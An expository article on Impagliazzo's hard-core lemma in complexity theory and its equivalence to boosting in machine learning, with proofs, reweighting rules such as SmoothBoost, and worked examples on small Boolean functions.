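# The hard-core lemma and hardness amplification as the counterpart of boosting

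## Background: average-case hardness, boosting and how they correspond

Hardness amplification is a family of techniques in computational complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. *Average-Case Complexity* (Bogdanov and Trevisan, 2008) describes the goal as turning a problem on which every efficient algorithm makes a noticeable share of mistakes into a related problem that no efficient algorithm solves noticeably better than by guessing. Cryptography depends on problems of the second kind, because a cipher is insecure if an attacker can break it even one time in a hundred.

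The main tool is the hard-core lemma, which Russell Impagliazzo proved in 1995. Roughly, if every small program errs on at least a small fraction of a function's inputs, then there is a sizeable set of inputs on which no somewhat smaller program does much better than a coin flip. Boosting, a technique from machine learning, combines predictors that are each a little better than chance into one that is almost always right. The lemma is the contrapositive of boosting, so the two are equivalent in the same way that "if A then B" is equivalent to "if not B then not A".

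### Mild hardness and advantage

A Boolean function f takes a string of n bits and returns one bit. For example, the majority of three bits is 1 when at least two of x1, x2 and x3 are 1. A circuit is a program for one input length, built from simple gates such as AND, OR and NOT, and its size is the number of gates. The circuit (x1 AND x2) OR (x1 AND x3) OR (x2 AND x3) computes the majority of three bits and has size 5. Circuits are a generous model of a solver with limited resources, because a designer may choose a new circuit for each input length and build useful facts about that length into the wiring. This makes a proof that all circuits of a given size fail a stronger result.

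In average-case hardness, a function is δ-hard for size s if every circuit of size at most s gives the wrong answer on at least a fraction δ of the inputs. For example, there are 1,048,576 strings of 20 bits, so if a function on them is 0.01-hard for size 1,000, every circuit of up to 1,000 gates errs on at least 10,486 strings. Worst-case hardness is a much weaker condition, requiring only that every circuit of size at most s err on at least one input.

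A coin flip answers a yes-or-no question correctly half the time, so a predictor is judged by how much better it does than that. Its advantage γ is its accuracy minus 1/2, so a circuit that is right on 75% of inputs has advantage 0.25. Its correlation with f is its accuracy minus its error rate, here 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. Correlation is always twice the advantage, as the definitions in Radhakrishnan's *Levin's Proof of Yao's XOR Lemma* show. The literature uses both, often with ε for the advantage, so it is easy to lose a factor of two when comparing papers. A predictor with accuracy well below 1/2 is as useful as one with accuracy well above it, because its answers can be reversed.

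### Where the mistakes fall

If a function is δ-hard, every small circuit computes it incorrectly on at least a fraction δ of inputs, but the set of inputs can differ from circuit to circuit. One circuit may use its gates to get certain difficult inputs right, while another uses them on different ones. If each fails on 1% of inputs, the two sets of failures may have nothing in common. *The sample complexity of smooth boosting and the tightness of the hardcore theorem* (Blanc, Hayderi and colleagues, 2024) introduces the lemma with this observation.

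If f is hard for larger circuits, the mistakes of smaller ones must overlap. Suppose three circuits of size s′ each err on 1% of inputs, and no two err on the same input. Then their majority vote is right everywhere and uses only 3s′ + 5 gates. If f is 0.01-hard for size 3s′ + 5, that cannot happen, and for any three circuits of size s′ there must be at least 1% of inputs on which two or more of them err. This argument does not show whether the overlap falls on different inputs when the three circuits change.

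Impagliazzo's lemma gives a single set of inputs that is hard for all small circuits at once. In Bogdanov and Trevisan's version, if f is δ-hard for size s, then for every γ there is a set H, containing a fraction δ of all inputs, on which no circuit of size s′ has advantage above γ. Here s′ is s multiplied by a polynomial in γ and δ, which makes it a good deal smaller than s. H is called a hard-core set. Small circuits are right about half the time on H; if a circuit were always wrong, reversing its answers would make it always right. Goldreich, Nisan and Wigderson (1995), in *On Yao's XOR-Lemma*, warn readers that this usage differs from the "hard-core predicate" of cryptography, which is a single bit that is difficult to predict from the output of a function.

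Proofs usually start with a measure, which gives each input a weight between 0 and 1. Its density is the average weight. For example, a measure with weight 1 on half the inputs and 0.5 on the rest has density 0.75. A set is the special case in which every weight is 0 or 1. Dividing the weights by their total turns a measure into a probability distribution. If the density is at least δ, this distribution gives no input more than 1/δ times its uniform probability. Such distributions are called smooth. A hard-core measure is defined like a hard-core set, but with weights in place of membership. Including each input at random with probability equal to its weight turns a hard-core measure into a hard-core set, with a slightly weaker bound on advantage.

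The lemma is useful because the hard core is dense. If a hard core covers 1% of inputs, a uniformly random input falls in it with probability 1%, and at least one of 500 independent random inputs does with probability above 99%. A distribution concentrated on a few strings could be just as hard, but a random input would almost never be one of them.

### Boosting

Boosting began as a question about the learning model that Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. In this model, a learner sees random examples with correct labels and must output a predictor that does well on further inputs from the same unknown distribution. Under every distribution, a strong learner must reach any accuracy short of perfection that the user names, while a weak learner only has to do slightly better than guessing. Michael Kearns and Valiant asked whether a weak learner can always be used to build a strong one.

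Schapire (1990), in *The Strength of Weak Learnability*, proved that every weakly learnable class is strongly learnable. Kearns had already pointed out that running the weak learner many times and taking a majority vote can fail, because the learner may return the same predictor every time. Schapire therefore changed the distribution between runs. The first predictor is trained on the original distribution. The second is trained on a reweighted distribution on which the first is right exactly half the time, so the learner can't return the first predictor again. The third is trained on the inputs where the first two disagree. If each predictor has error at most a on its own distribution, their majority vote has error at most 3a² − 2a³ on the original. This reduces an error of 40% to 35.2%, and applying the construction recursively makes the error as small as desired.

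Ignoring the details of sampling, a weak learner is a procedure that, for each weighting of the inputs, returns a predictor with advantage at least γ. For example, to predict the majority of x1, x2 and x3, a procedure can try each variable as a guess and return the one that does best under the current weights. This procedure is a weak learner with γ = 1/6, for the reason given in the worked example below. A booster calls a weak learner on successive reweightings of the inputs and combines the predictors into an accurate one. The first booster was Schapire's nested vote.

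Boosting requires a weak learner that has an advantage for each weighting of the inputs, because an advantage under the uniform distribution alone may not be enough. Kearns and Valiant showed that monotone functions, in which changing an input bit from 0 to 1 never changes the answer from 1 to 0, are weakly but not strongly learnable under the uniform distribution. An advantage on average over all inputs may come entirely from the easy ones, leaving boosting no advantage on the hard ones to build on.

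For questions with more than two possible answers, the right requirement for boosting is still an accuracy above one half. Schapire considers a question with three possible answers, 0, 1 and 2, where 2 is easy to recognise and 0 is difficult to tell from 1. A predictor that recognises every 2 and guesses between 0 and 1 otherwise is right at least half the time under any distribution. This is better than the one third that blind guessing would achieve, but no booster can improve on it.

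### The same theorem, read both ways

Fix a function f, a mild error rate δ, an advantage γ and suitable circuit sizes s′ < s. Boosting and the hard-core lemma then read as follows.

- Boosting: if for every measure of density at least δ some circuit of size s′ has advantage above γ, then some circuit of size s, which combines several of the small ones, is right on more than a fraction 1 − δ of all inputs.
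- The hard-core lemma: if no circuit of size s is right on more than a fraction 1 − δ of all inputs, then there is a measure of density at least δ on which no circuit of size s′ has advantage above γ.

Boosting and hardness amplification are contrapositives of each other. Rubinfeld and Forbes (2012) explain in *Lecture 21* that a function is not very hard if small circuits can weakly learn it, and not even slightly hard if they can strongly learn it. Klivans and Servedio (1999) worked out the correspondence in detail in *Boosting and Hard-Core Sets*, and it extends to the quantities that matter in each field.

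| In boosting | In the hard-core lemma |
|---|---|
| a weighting on which the booster calls the weak learner | a candidate hard-core measure |
| a predictor with advantage γ on that weighting | a circuit of size s′ that rules the candidate out |
| the final combined predictor | a circuit of size s that contradicts δ-hardness |
| the number of rounds | the gap between s and s′ |
| the smoothness of the weightings | the density of the hard core |

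The last row shows why the first statement is restricted to dense measures. A general booster may concentrate its weight on a few hard inputs, and the resulting lemma would then guarantee only a tiny hard core. A smooth booster never concentrates its weight in this way.

Learning has no counterpart in the hard-core lemma. A weak learner must find its predictor from examples in reasonable time, whereas the lemma concerns only whether a small circuit with the required advantage exists. The proof supplies the booster with such a circuit whenever it needs a predictor.

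Klivans and Servedio remark that boosting and hardness amplification seem on the surface to have opposite goals, and in their applications they do. Boosting raises a solver's success rate on a fixed problem, while amplification makes the problem harder for every solver below a certain size. The hard-core lemma on its own only identifies where f is hard, without improving a solver or making f harder. Making a harder problem takes a further step, such as asking for the XOR of f on several independent inputs (XOR is 1 when an odd number of its arguments are 1).

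A function may have a perfect circuit of size s and still have a hard core against circuits of size s′, if no vote over small circuits can reproduce what the perfect circuit does. So the two statements also don't divide all functions into boostable and hard ones.

### Majority of three bits

Let f be the majority of three bits, and let the only predictors be the bits x1, x2 and x3. Predictor x1 is wrong only when x2 and x3 both differ from x1, which happens on 100 and 011. So it is right on 6 of the 8 inputs, and by symmetry so are the other two. Each predictor therefore has advantage 1/4 under uniform weights.

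All three predictors are right on 000 and 111, and exactly two are right on each of the other six inputs. So for any weights on the eight inputs that add up to 1, the three weighted accuracies add up to at least 2, and at least one of them is 2/3 or more. Spreading the weight evenly over the six mixed inputs holds the best accuracy to exactly 2/3, because each bit is right on four of them. Therefore f has no hard core against single bits for any γ below 1/6, whether or not the measure is dense. The vote of the three predictors is always right, because f is that vote.

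A second function, g, illustrates the alternative. It is 1 when x1 is 1, and the XOR of x2 and x3 otherwise. The best single bit is again right on 6 of the 8 inputs, and here that bit is x1. But on the four inputs with x1 = 0, each of the three bits is right exactly twice. Those four inputs are a hard-core set of density 1/2 on which no predictor has any advantage, and no weighted vote over the three bits can get all of them right. The plain majority vote, which is perfect for f, is right on only 4 of the 8 inputs for g. The best predictor's overall accuracy is 75% for both functions, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

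With an odd number k of bits instead of three, the same counting argument guarantees only that some bit has an advantage of 1/(2k), because a weighting can concentrate on inputs where the vote is nearly tied. Blanc and colleagues show that on sets of any fixed density, some bit has an advantage of order 1/√k, which is much larger when k is large, because near-ties are too rare to fill such a set.

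### How the two subjects met

Andrew Yao presented the first amplification theorem, the XOR lemma, in talks about his 1982 paper on trapdoor functions. Goldreich and colleagues point out that the lemma does not appear in the printed paper, although many later papers cite it as the source. Leonid Levin published the first proof in 1987, for the special case of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert.

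Schapire observed in his 1990 paper that, by the contrapositive of boosting, if nobody can learn a class of functions to 99.9% accuracy, then under some distribution nobody can learn it even slightly better than guessing. He also proved that any function without polynomial-size circuits has a family of distributions under which small circuits cannot even weakly approximate it. This is close to the hard-core lemma, but it starts from worst-case hardness and gives no control over density, so the hard distributions might be concentrated on a vanishing fraction of inputs. In 1993, Dan Boneh and Richard Lipton applied a hardness result to learning, using Yao's lemma to show that weak and strong learning coincide for certain classes of functions under the uniform distribution.

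Impagliazzo's 1995 paper added the guarantee that the hard distribution is dense, and used it to give a new proof of the XOR lemma. Four years later, Klivans and Servedio showed that the procedure in Impagliazzo's proof is itself a boosting algorithm, at least when it starts from the uniform distribution. They credited Schapire with first noticing that boosting implies hard distributions. They used existing boosters to prove a hard-core lemma with a smaller loss in circuit size, and used Impagliazzo's procedure to get a faster algorithm for a well-known learning problem. According to Blanc and colleagues, every known proof of the hard-core lemma fits the smooth boosting framework.

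Shimizu and Yasunaga (2026), in *Hardness Amplification Beyond Boolean Functions*, observe that known proofs of the XOR lemma take a majority vote over weak solvers, which limits the proofs to yes-or-no functions. They replace the vote with an argument about entropy and prove a version for functions with values modulo a prime p, where the sum of enough independent copies is almost impossible to predict correctly more than one time in p. The restriction to primes is necessary. A random function with values 0 and 2 modulo 4 is hard to predict, but its sums also take only those two values, so a guess between them is right half the time, rather than one time in four, however many copies are added.

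## Extracting the hard core by running a boosting algorithm

Impagliazzo proves the hard-core lemma with a loop that starts by giving all inputs equal weight and taking a small circuit that does better than guessing. Each later round lowers the weight of the inputs that the circuits so far already answer correctly, then takes a small circuit that does better than guessing under the new weights. If f is δ-hard, the loop must stop at a hard core, which is a measure of density at least δ on which no small circuit does noticeably better than guessing.

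Impagliazzo wrote down the argument in an informal note in August 1994, a year before the published paper. Skyum (1994) printed the note in *Complexity Theory*, along with other material from a conference in Aarhus.

### The statement with its parameters

In Impagliazzo's version of the lemma, if a function f is δ-hard for size s, then for every γ it has a hard-core set of density at least δ against circuits of size cγ²δ²s, where c is a fixed constant. He states the result in terms of correlation, so his ε is 2γ. Later proofs raise the density from δ to 2δ, the most that δ-hardness can guarantee.

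Kumar (2025) shows in *Most Juntas Saturate the Hardcore Lemma* that such a set is easy to find for a single circuit. If the circuit is wrong on a fraction δ of inputs, those inputs and an equal number that it gets right form a set of density 2δ, on which the circuit is right exactly half the time. The lemma is stronger because it gives one set for all small circuits.

The loss in circuit size is large. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.1, the factor γ²δ² is one in a million. Every function on n bits has a circuit with roughly 2ⁿ/n gates, so no function on 20 bits can be hard for circuits with much more than 52,000 gates. A millionth of that is less than one gate, so the lemma in this form gives no useful bound. On 40 bits the limit is about 27 billion gates, so the hard core can be hard for circuits with up to about 27,000 gates.

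### Discarding solved inputs when answers are checkable

Impagliazzo introduces the proof with an easier case, in which a solver can check any proposed answer. Inverting a one-way function is an example, since applying the function to a proposed answer shows whether it is right. He assumes that every circuit of a certain size fails on at least 1% of inputs. He then looks for a much smaller circuit that solves at least a tenth of the inputs, discards the inputs it solves, and looks for another that solves at least a tenth of the remainder.

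If this search fails while at least 1% of inputs remain, the remaining inputs are a hard core. Otherwise, the remainder eventually drops below 1%. A larger circuit can then run all the circuits found and output the first answer that passes the check. It solves more than 99% of inputs, which contradicts the assumption.

Each round discards at least 0.1% of all inputs, so there are at most 1,000 rounds. Impagliazzo notes that this bound is too high. The remainder shrinks by a tenth each round, so it falls below 1% after 44 rounds.

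Answers to yes-or-no questions cannot be checked this way. If six circuits answer yes on some input and four answer no, the larger circuit has no way to identify the correct answer and can only take a majority vote. Getting an input right with one circuit is therefore not enough, because later circuits may outvote it. Impagliazzo therefore reduces an input's weight gradually, as the correct votes build up a lead over the wrong ones.

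### The weighting rule

After some number of rounds, let N(x) be the number of circuits that are right on input x minus the number that are wrong. The majority vote is right on x exactly when this lead is positive. Write θ for 2γδ. The weight of x in the next round is then

- 1 if N(x) is zero or negative;
- 1 − θN(x) if N(x) lies between 0 and 1/θ;
- 0 if N(x) is 1/θ or more.

With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.1, θ is 0.002. Before the first round, every input has a lead of 0 and a weight of 1. An input's weight falls by 0.002 for each vote in its lead and is 0 once the lead reaches 500. The input can regain weight if later circuits get it wrong and bring its lead back below 500.

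The weights depend on f, which no small circuit computes correctly everywhere. This is not a problem, because the weights only determine which circuits take part in the final vote and are not used in the vote itself.

### Why the density must fall

Suppose the lemma fails for measures, so that for every measure of density at least δ, some circuit of size s′ has advantage at least γ. Then the loop can continue as long as the density stays at least δ. The proof bounds how many iterations this can last.

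In each round, every input gets a score equal to its current weight if the new circuit is right on it, and minus that weight if the circuit is wrong. The average score over all inputs equals the density of the measure times the circuit's correlation with f under it. The density is at least δ and the correlation at least 2γ, so the average score is at least θ in every round. After T rounds, the total score averaged over all inputs is at least θT.

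Rubinfeld and Forbes arrange these scores in a table with one row per input and one column per round. Each column sums to at least θ2ⁿ. The remaining step is to show that no row has a very large sum.

Impagliazzo compares the lead of an input to an elevator that starts on the ground floor. Each circuit moves the elevator up one floor if it is right on the input and down one if it is wrong. An elevator that goes from floor 3 to floor 4 several times must return from 4 to 3 in between. So the upward and downward moves between any two adjacent floors can be paired, with at most one left over.

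In a matched pair between floors k and k + 1, the upward move adds the weight at floor k to the row, and the downward move subtracts the weight at floor k + 1. These weights differ by at most θ, so the pair adds at most θ. T rounds contain at most T/2 pairs, which together add at most θT/2.

If the elevator ends above the ground floor, the leftover moves are upward, one for each floor between the ground and where it ends. Moves from floor 1/θ or higher score nothing, so the leftover moves add at most 1/θ. If it ends below the ground floor, the leftover moves are downward and reduce the total. Every row therefore sums to at most 1/θ + θT/2.

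The average row sum is at least θT, so θT ≤ 1/θ + θT/2. This rearranges to T ≤ 2/θ² = 1/(2γ²δ²). With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.1, the density must fall below 1% within 500,000 rounds.

The weights must fall gradually. If an input kept its full weight at a lead of 0 and lost all of it at a lead of 1, its lead could alternate between 0 and 1 forever, scoring 1 on each upward move and 0 on each downward move. The circuits would then have a good advantage in every round without making lasting progress. Under Impagliazzo's rule, each trip up and down adds at most θ to the score.

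### The contradiction

When the density falls below δ, every input on which the majority vote is wrong or tied still has weight 1. The fraction of such inputs is therefore at most the density, which is less than δ, so the majority vote is right on more than a fraction 1 − δ of all inputs.

The majority vote must also fit within size s. Let s′ be γ²δ²s. The vote combines at most 1/(2γ²δ²) circuits of size s′, which use at most s/2 gates in total. The remaining s/2 gates are enough to count the votes, because a majority circuit needs only a fixed number of gates per vote. So a circuit of size s is right on more than a fraction 1 − δ of inputs, which contradicts the assumption that f is δ-hard for size s. Therefore, some measure of density at least δ has no circuit of size s′ with advantage γ.

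The proof can also be read as a search for a hard core. For a δ-hard function, the loop must reach a round in which no suitable circuit exists, and the current measure is then a hard core. The search is not practical, since there may be no fast way to find the circuits or to establish that none exists.

Lu, Tsai and Wu (2011), in *Complexity of Hard-Core Set Proofs*, point out that the argument works for any class of functions, not just small circuits. If f has no hard core against the class, then a vote over a limited number of functions in the class is close to f. The argument must therefore start by assuming that f is hard for such votes as well as for the individual functions.

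### From a million rounds to a few hundred

Ignoring constants, Impagliazzo's proof uses 1/(γ²δ²) rounds, and later proofs use about ln(1/δ)/γ². For δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.1, that is 1,000,000 rounds and about 460 rounds, respectively. With the constants included, the bounds are 500,000 and about 3,700.

The original needs many rounds because it averages the scores over all inputs. A measure of density 0.01 may have all its weight on 1% of the inputs, and a circuit with an advantage of 0.1 on that measure then adds only 0.002 to the average. The factor δ enters a second time through the number of floors, because the weights must decline slowly enough that moves up and down do not cancel such small gains. The easier case with checkable answers had a similar gap between the 1,000 rounds given by the simple count and the 44 needed.

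Impagliazzo's 1995 paper includes a different proof by Noam Nisan. According to Klivans and Servedio, it gives a bound of about ln(2/(γδ))/γ², or 760 in the example, again ignoring constants. Klivans and Servedio reduced this to ln(1/δ)/γ² by running one existing booster inside another. Their final circuit is a majority of majorities, and their hard core is slightly less dense. Kale's *Boosting and hard-core set constructions* (2007) achieves the same number of rounds with a single majority vote and the full density δ.

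Kale's loop also starts from the uniform distribution. After each round, it multiplies the weight of every input that the new circuit got right by 1 − γ/4 and leaves the other weights unchanged. It then replaces the result with the closest smooth distribution, as measured by relative entropy. The relative entropy between distributions p and q is the sum of p(x) ln(p(x)/q(x)) over all x. It measures how far p is from q and is never negative.

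To see why this is faster, suppose that after T rounds there is still a set E of density at least δ such that, on each input in E, less than a 1/2 + γ/4 fraction of the circuits in the vote are right. Kale tracks the relative entropy between the uniform distribution on E and the current distribution.

- At the start it is at most ln(1/δ), because E contains at least a fraction δ of the inputs.
- Every circuit has accuracy of at least 1/2 + γ on the distribution of its own round, but on E the circuits average less than 1/2 + γ/4. The inputs in E therefore lose less weight than the rest, and the relative entropy falls by at least γ²/8 per round on average.
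- Moving to the closest smooth distribution never increases it, because the uniform distribution on E is itself smooth.

Since relative entropy cannot drop below zero, T is at most 8 ln(1/δ)/γ². After that many rounds no such set E can exist, so the vote is right on more than a fraction 1 − δ of inputs. The progress per round no longer depends on the density δ, which affects the bound only through the logarithm in the starting value.

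In *The Uniform Hardcore Lemma via Approximate Bregman Projections*, Barak, Hardt and Kale kept this number of rounds and made each one efficient, so a fast weak learner for dense measures yields a fast algorithm for building the final circuit. Fewer rounds also reduce the loss in circuit size in the lemma itself: the hard core is now hard for circuits of size about γ²s/ln(1/δ), compared with γ²δ²s in Impagliazzo's result. Blanc and colleagues proved that the factor γ² is unavoidable in general.

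### Turning the measure into a set

The loop produces a measure, but proving the lemma requires a set. Including each input at random with probability equal to its weight turns the measure into a set. Impagliazzo regarded this step as a technicality because he expected a measure to be enough for every application.

The size of the set is easy to control. A measure of density 0.01 on 40 bits gives a set with about 11 billion members on average, with a standard deviation of at most about 105,000. Impagliazzo's proof needs the set to be at least as large as its average, which happens about half the time. He admits in the note to "fudging a bit" here, but a shortfall of a few standard deviations would be less than 0.01% of the average size.

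For a single circuit with advantage at most γ on the measure, the number of right answers minus the number of wrong answers on the random set is a sum of independent terms, one for each input. Its average is at most 2γ times the expected size of the set. For the circuit to have an advantage above 2γ on a set of at least the expected size, the sum would have to exceed 4γ times the expected size. By a Chernoff bound, which limits how likely a sum of independent terms is to be far from its average, the probability of this is at most exp(−8γ²δ²2ⁿ).

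That is the probability for one circuit, but the set must be hard for every circuit of size s′. Impagliazzo bounds the number of such circuits by (2(2n + s′))^(2s′). With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.1, n = 40 and s′ = 27,000, there are at most about e^590,000 circuits, and each has an advantage above 0.2 with probability at most about e^−8,800,000. Multiplying the two bounds shows that the probability that any circuit has such an advantage is at most about e^−8,200,000, so almost every random set of sufficient size is hard for all of them.

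In this version the bound on advantage doubles, from γ on the measure to 2γ on the set. To get a bound of γ on the set, one can run the loop with γ/2, which makes the permitted circuits four times smaller.

Sampling works because there are far fewer small circuits than possible sets. If the class contained every function, one of them would be correct on every input in any set, even a random one. *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration* (2023) states the limit on the size of the class explicitly in a more general version of the lemma. In that version, the number of predictors can be at most exponential, up to constants, in the product of the number of inputs, the square of the error tolerance and the square of the hard core's density.

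### A four-bit example

Let f be the function of four bits that equals x1 XOR x2 when x3 and x4 are both 1, and x1 otherwise. The predictors are the single bits, their negations, and the constants 0 and 1. The best predictor is x1, which is wrong only on 0111 and 1111, or 1/8 of the 16 inputs.

The four inputs with x3 = x4 = 1 are a hard core of density 1/4. On these inputs f is the XOR of x1 and x2, and every predictor is right on exactly two of them. No measure of higher density can reduce x1's advantage to zero, because that requires equal weight on the inputs x1 gets right and those it gets wrong, and x1 gets only two inputs wrong.

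Impagliazzo's loop finds a different hard core. With δ = 1/8 and γ = 0.1, θ is 0.025. In the first round x1 is the only predictor with any advantage, so the loop adds it to the vote. The 14 inputs that x1 gets right fall to weight 0.975, and the other two stay at 1. x1 remains the only choice through round 32, after which the 14 inputs have weight 0.2 each, for a total of 2.8, against a total of 2 for the other two. The accuracy of x1 is now 2.8/4.8, or about 58%, so its advantage has dropped below 0.1. Every other predictor is right on at most half the weight. The loop therefore stops at a measure of density 4.8/16 = 0.3, well above δ.

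Suppose the function is the majority of three bits and the predictors are x1, x2 and x3, with γ = 1/6 and δ = 1/8. Some bit always has the required advantage, so the loop can always continue, and a learner that returns the best bit cycles through all three. The vote is correct on every input after three rounds, but the density takes 61 rounds to fall below 1/8, because an input doesn't lose much weight until the lead of correct votes over wrong ones has grown. The general bound for these values is 1,152 rounds.

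In the four-bit example, the loop's vote consists of 32 copies of x1 and is wrong on 1/8 of the inputs. A better vote answers 1 exactly when 2x1 + x2 + 0.6x3 + 0.6x4 is at least 2. If x1 = 1, the total is always at least 2, so the vote answers 1 and is wrong only on 1111. If x1 = 0, the total reaches 2 only on 0111, where it is 2.2 and the correct answer is 1. So this vote is right on 15 of the 16 inputs.

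No weighted vote can be right on all 16 inputs, because with x3 = x4 = 1 it would have to compute the XOR of x1 and x2. The totals for 01 and 10 would have to reach the threshold, and those for 00 and 11 would have to fall short. But the first two totals have the same sum as the last two, so this is impossible.

Each single predictor is wrong on half of the hard core, which has density 1/4, so it errs on at least 1/8 of all inputs. Gopalan, Prabhakaran and Tankala (2026) derive such bounds in another way in *Universal Hardness From Masking Channels*. If we replace f's answers outside the hard core with coin flips, no predictor in the class can do better than chance, so each disagrees with the altered answers half the time. The coin flips change 3/8 of the answers on average, so each predictor must disagree with the original f on at least 1/2 − 3/8 = 1/8 of inputs. Neither argument applies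 to the weighted vote, which is right on three of the four inputs in the hard core.

Gopalan and colleagues state the lemma for any class of predictors. Either a threshold on the average of about ln(1/δ)/γ² members of the class is correct on at least a fraction 1 − δ of inputs, or there is a measure of density at least 2δ on which no member has an advantage above γ. Both hold in the four-bit example for δ = 1/16, because the weighted vote is correct on 15/16 of inputs and the hard core has density 1/4.

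A hard core against single predictors does not imply that votes over them are equally limited. The errors of single predictors alone also do not imply a hard core, as the majority of three bits shows. To guarantee a hard core against the predictors, the lemma has to assume that f is hard for the stronger class of votes over them. For circuits, the predictors have size s′ and the votes have size up to s, so the lemma assumes hardness at the larger size.

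## Choosing a reweighting rule that keeps the hard core large

The density of the hard core depends on how the boosting loop reweights the inputs. If the rule lets most of the weight build up on a few inputs, the hard core can be tiny. In learning, the same rule makes a booster concentrate on mislabelled examples, because good predictors keep disagreeing with the wrong labels. Capping the weight of each input avoids both problems.

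### AdaBoost's exponential weights

AdaBoost, which Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire published in 1997, is the best-known booster. After each round it adjusts the weights so that the inputs the latest predictor gets right have exactly half of the total weight. If every predictor has an advantage of 0.1, a wrong answer multiplies an input's weight by 1.5 relative to a right answer. After 20 rounds, an input that every predictor got wrong has about 3,300 times the weight of one that every predictor got right.

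AdaBoost brings the error down to δ quickly, in at most ln(1/δ)/(2γ²) rounds, which is about 230 for δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.1. But if one label in a sample of 1,000 is wrong and the first predictor is right on the other 999 examples, AdaBoost gives half of the total weight to the mislabelled example in the second round.

In the hard-core lemma, the weight can't shrink to one or two inputs, because a circuit can store the answers to some inputs in its wiring. But a circuit of 27,000 gates on 40 bits can store only a few hundred answers, out of about a trillion inputs.

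*Smooth Boosting and Learning with Malicious Noise* (Servedio, 2003) uses an example to show why capping each example's weight helps with bad data. Suppose that a weak learner works as long as bad examples carry at most 10% of the weight, and that 1% of the m examples are bad. If a booster gives some examples a weight of 20/m, the bad ones may carry 20% and the weak learner may fail. Capping every weight at 10/m keeps the bad examples' share to at most 10%.

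### SmoothBoost

Servedio's own booster, SmoothBoost, follows Impagliazzo's loop but reduces the weights by multiplication instead of subtraction. Each example has a score N, which starts at 0. Let τ be γ/(2 + γ). After each round, N rises by 1 − τ if the new predictor is right on the example and falls by 1 + τ if it is wrong. The weight in the next round is then

- 1 if N is negative;
- (1 − γ)^(N/2) if N is zero or positive.

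The stopping rule and the final majority vote are the same as Impagliazzo's. With γ = 0.1, an example that the first ten predictors all get right has weight 0.61, while one that they all get wrong still has weight 1. Under AdaBoost, with an advantage of 0.1 in each round, the first example's weight would be about 0.017 times the second's.

While the loop runs, the density is at least δ, so no example has more than 1/(δm) of the total weight. For δ = 0.01, no example in the sample of 1,000 with one wrong label has more than 10% of the weight. The final vote is right on more than a fraction 1 − δ of the examples, as under Impagliazzo's rule, but on those examples the share of right votes also exceeds the share of wrong votes by a margin of more than τ.

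SmoothBoost takes fewer than 2/(δγ²√(1 − γ)) rounds, or about 21,000 for δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.1, compared with 500,000 for Impagliazzo's rule. Servedio's proof again pairs upward and downward moves of the score. The predictors' weighted correlation with the correct labels, summed over all rounds, is at least 2γ times the total weight of those rounds. Because neighbouring weights differ by a fixed proportion, the paired moves and the adjustment τ contribute at most γ times that total. The rest, at least γ times the total, must come from unpaired upward moves, which add less than 2/(γ√(1 − γ)) per example. Each round's total weight is at least δm, which gives the bound on the number of rounds.

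SmoothBoost must be given γ in advance, whereas an adaptive booster adjusts to each predictor's actual advantage. Gavinsky (2003) gave the first booster that is both smooth and adaptive in *Optimally-Smooth Adaptive Boosting and Application to Agnostic Learning*.

### Learning from corrupted examples

Servedio used SmoothBoost to learn linear threshold functions, which label a point yes or no depending on the side of a plane it lies on. In the malicious noise model, each example is bad with probability η, and an adversary who knows the target and the learner's state can choose the point and label of every bad example.

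Servedio's weak learner reverses the examples with negative labels, takes a weighted average of all the examples, and uses the average's direction to make predictions. Let ρ measure how far the good examples stay from the plane, on a scale from 0 to 1. The weak learner has an advantage of at least ρ/4 if the bad examples carry at most ρ/4 of the weight. SmoothBoost's cap keeps their weight within this limit whenever there are few enough of them.

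The combined algorithm reaches error ε as long as the noise rate is at most ερ/32. With ε = 0.1 and ρ = 0.2, it tolerates one bad example in 1,600. Michael Kearns and Ming Li proved that for many classes, no algorithm can reach error ε if the noise rate is ε/(1 + ε) or more, which is about 9% for ε = 0.1. Servedio's guarantee is far below this limit, but it matches the known guarantees for the Perceptron and related algorithms. An earlier version that used AdaBoost did not appear to work with malicious noise at all.

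Servedio also used the Kearns–Li limit to show that no booster can cap its weights much lower than SmoothBoost does. If some booster kept every weight below 1/(64δm), the same construction would learn a very simple class at a noise rate of 2ε, which is above the limit.

Kalai and Servedio (2005), in *Boosting in the Presence of Noise*, proved a different limit for data with random label errors. If one-way functions exist, no efficient booster that uses the weak learner as a black box can get the error below the noise rate.

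### Why the density cannot exceed about 2δ

Servedio's argument limits the density of a booster's weightings only up to a constant factor. For hard cores, a short calculation gives the constant. Suppose that some circuit of size s′ errs on exactly a fraction δ of all inputs, and that f has a hard core of density d against circuits of that size. The circuit is right on at most 1/2 + γ of the hard core, so its errors there make up at least d(1/2 − γ) of all inputs. This can't be more than δ, so

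d ≤ δ/(1/2 − γ) = 2δ/(1 − 2γ).

For δ = 0.01, the ceiling is 2.5% at γ = 0.1 and about 2.04% at γ = 0.01. The ceiling approaches 2δ as γ approaches zero. In the four-bit example, x1 errs on 1/8 of the inputs, so the ceiling at γ = 0.1 is 0.3125. Impagliazzo's loop stopped just below that, at 0.3.

The factor of 2 matters in cryptography. *Key Agreement from Weak Bit Agreement* (Holenstein, 2005) considers protocols that leave two parties with one bit each. The bits don't always agree, and an eavesdropper can often guess them. The paper determines when many runs of any such protocol are enough to create a reliable secret key. If the bits agree 90% of the time, the eavesdropper's accuracy on the runs where they agree must be below about 94.4%. The proof treats the bit as perfectly secret on a hard core of density 2δ. With a hard core of density δ, the same argument would require an accuracy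 below 88.9%.

### Reaching 2δ with a different vote

Holenstein's proof assumes that f has no hard core of density 2δ and builds a circuit that errs on less than a fraction δ of inputs. He uses the assumption to obtain a collection of circuits such that, for every set of density 2δ, a random circuit from the collection is right on a random input from that set more than half the time.

A majority vote over this collection may still err too often. The lead on an input is the share of right votes minus the share of wrong votes. Suppose that among the 2δ fraction of inputs with the smallest leads, the lead is −1% on nine tenths and 10% on the rest. The average lead is then 0.1%, so a random circuit from the collection is right slightly more than half the time on these inputs. But the majority is wrong on 90% of them, which is a 1.8δ fraction of all inputs.

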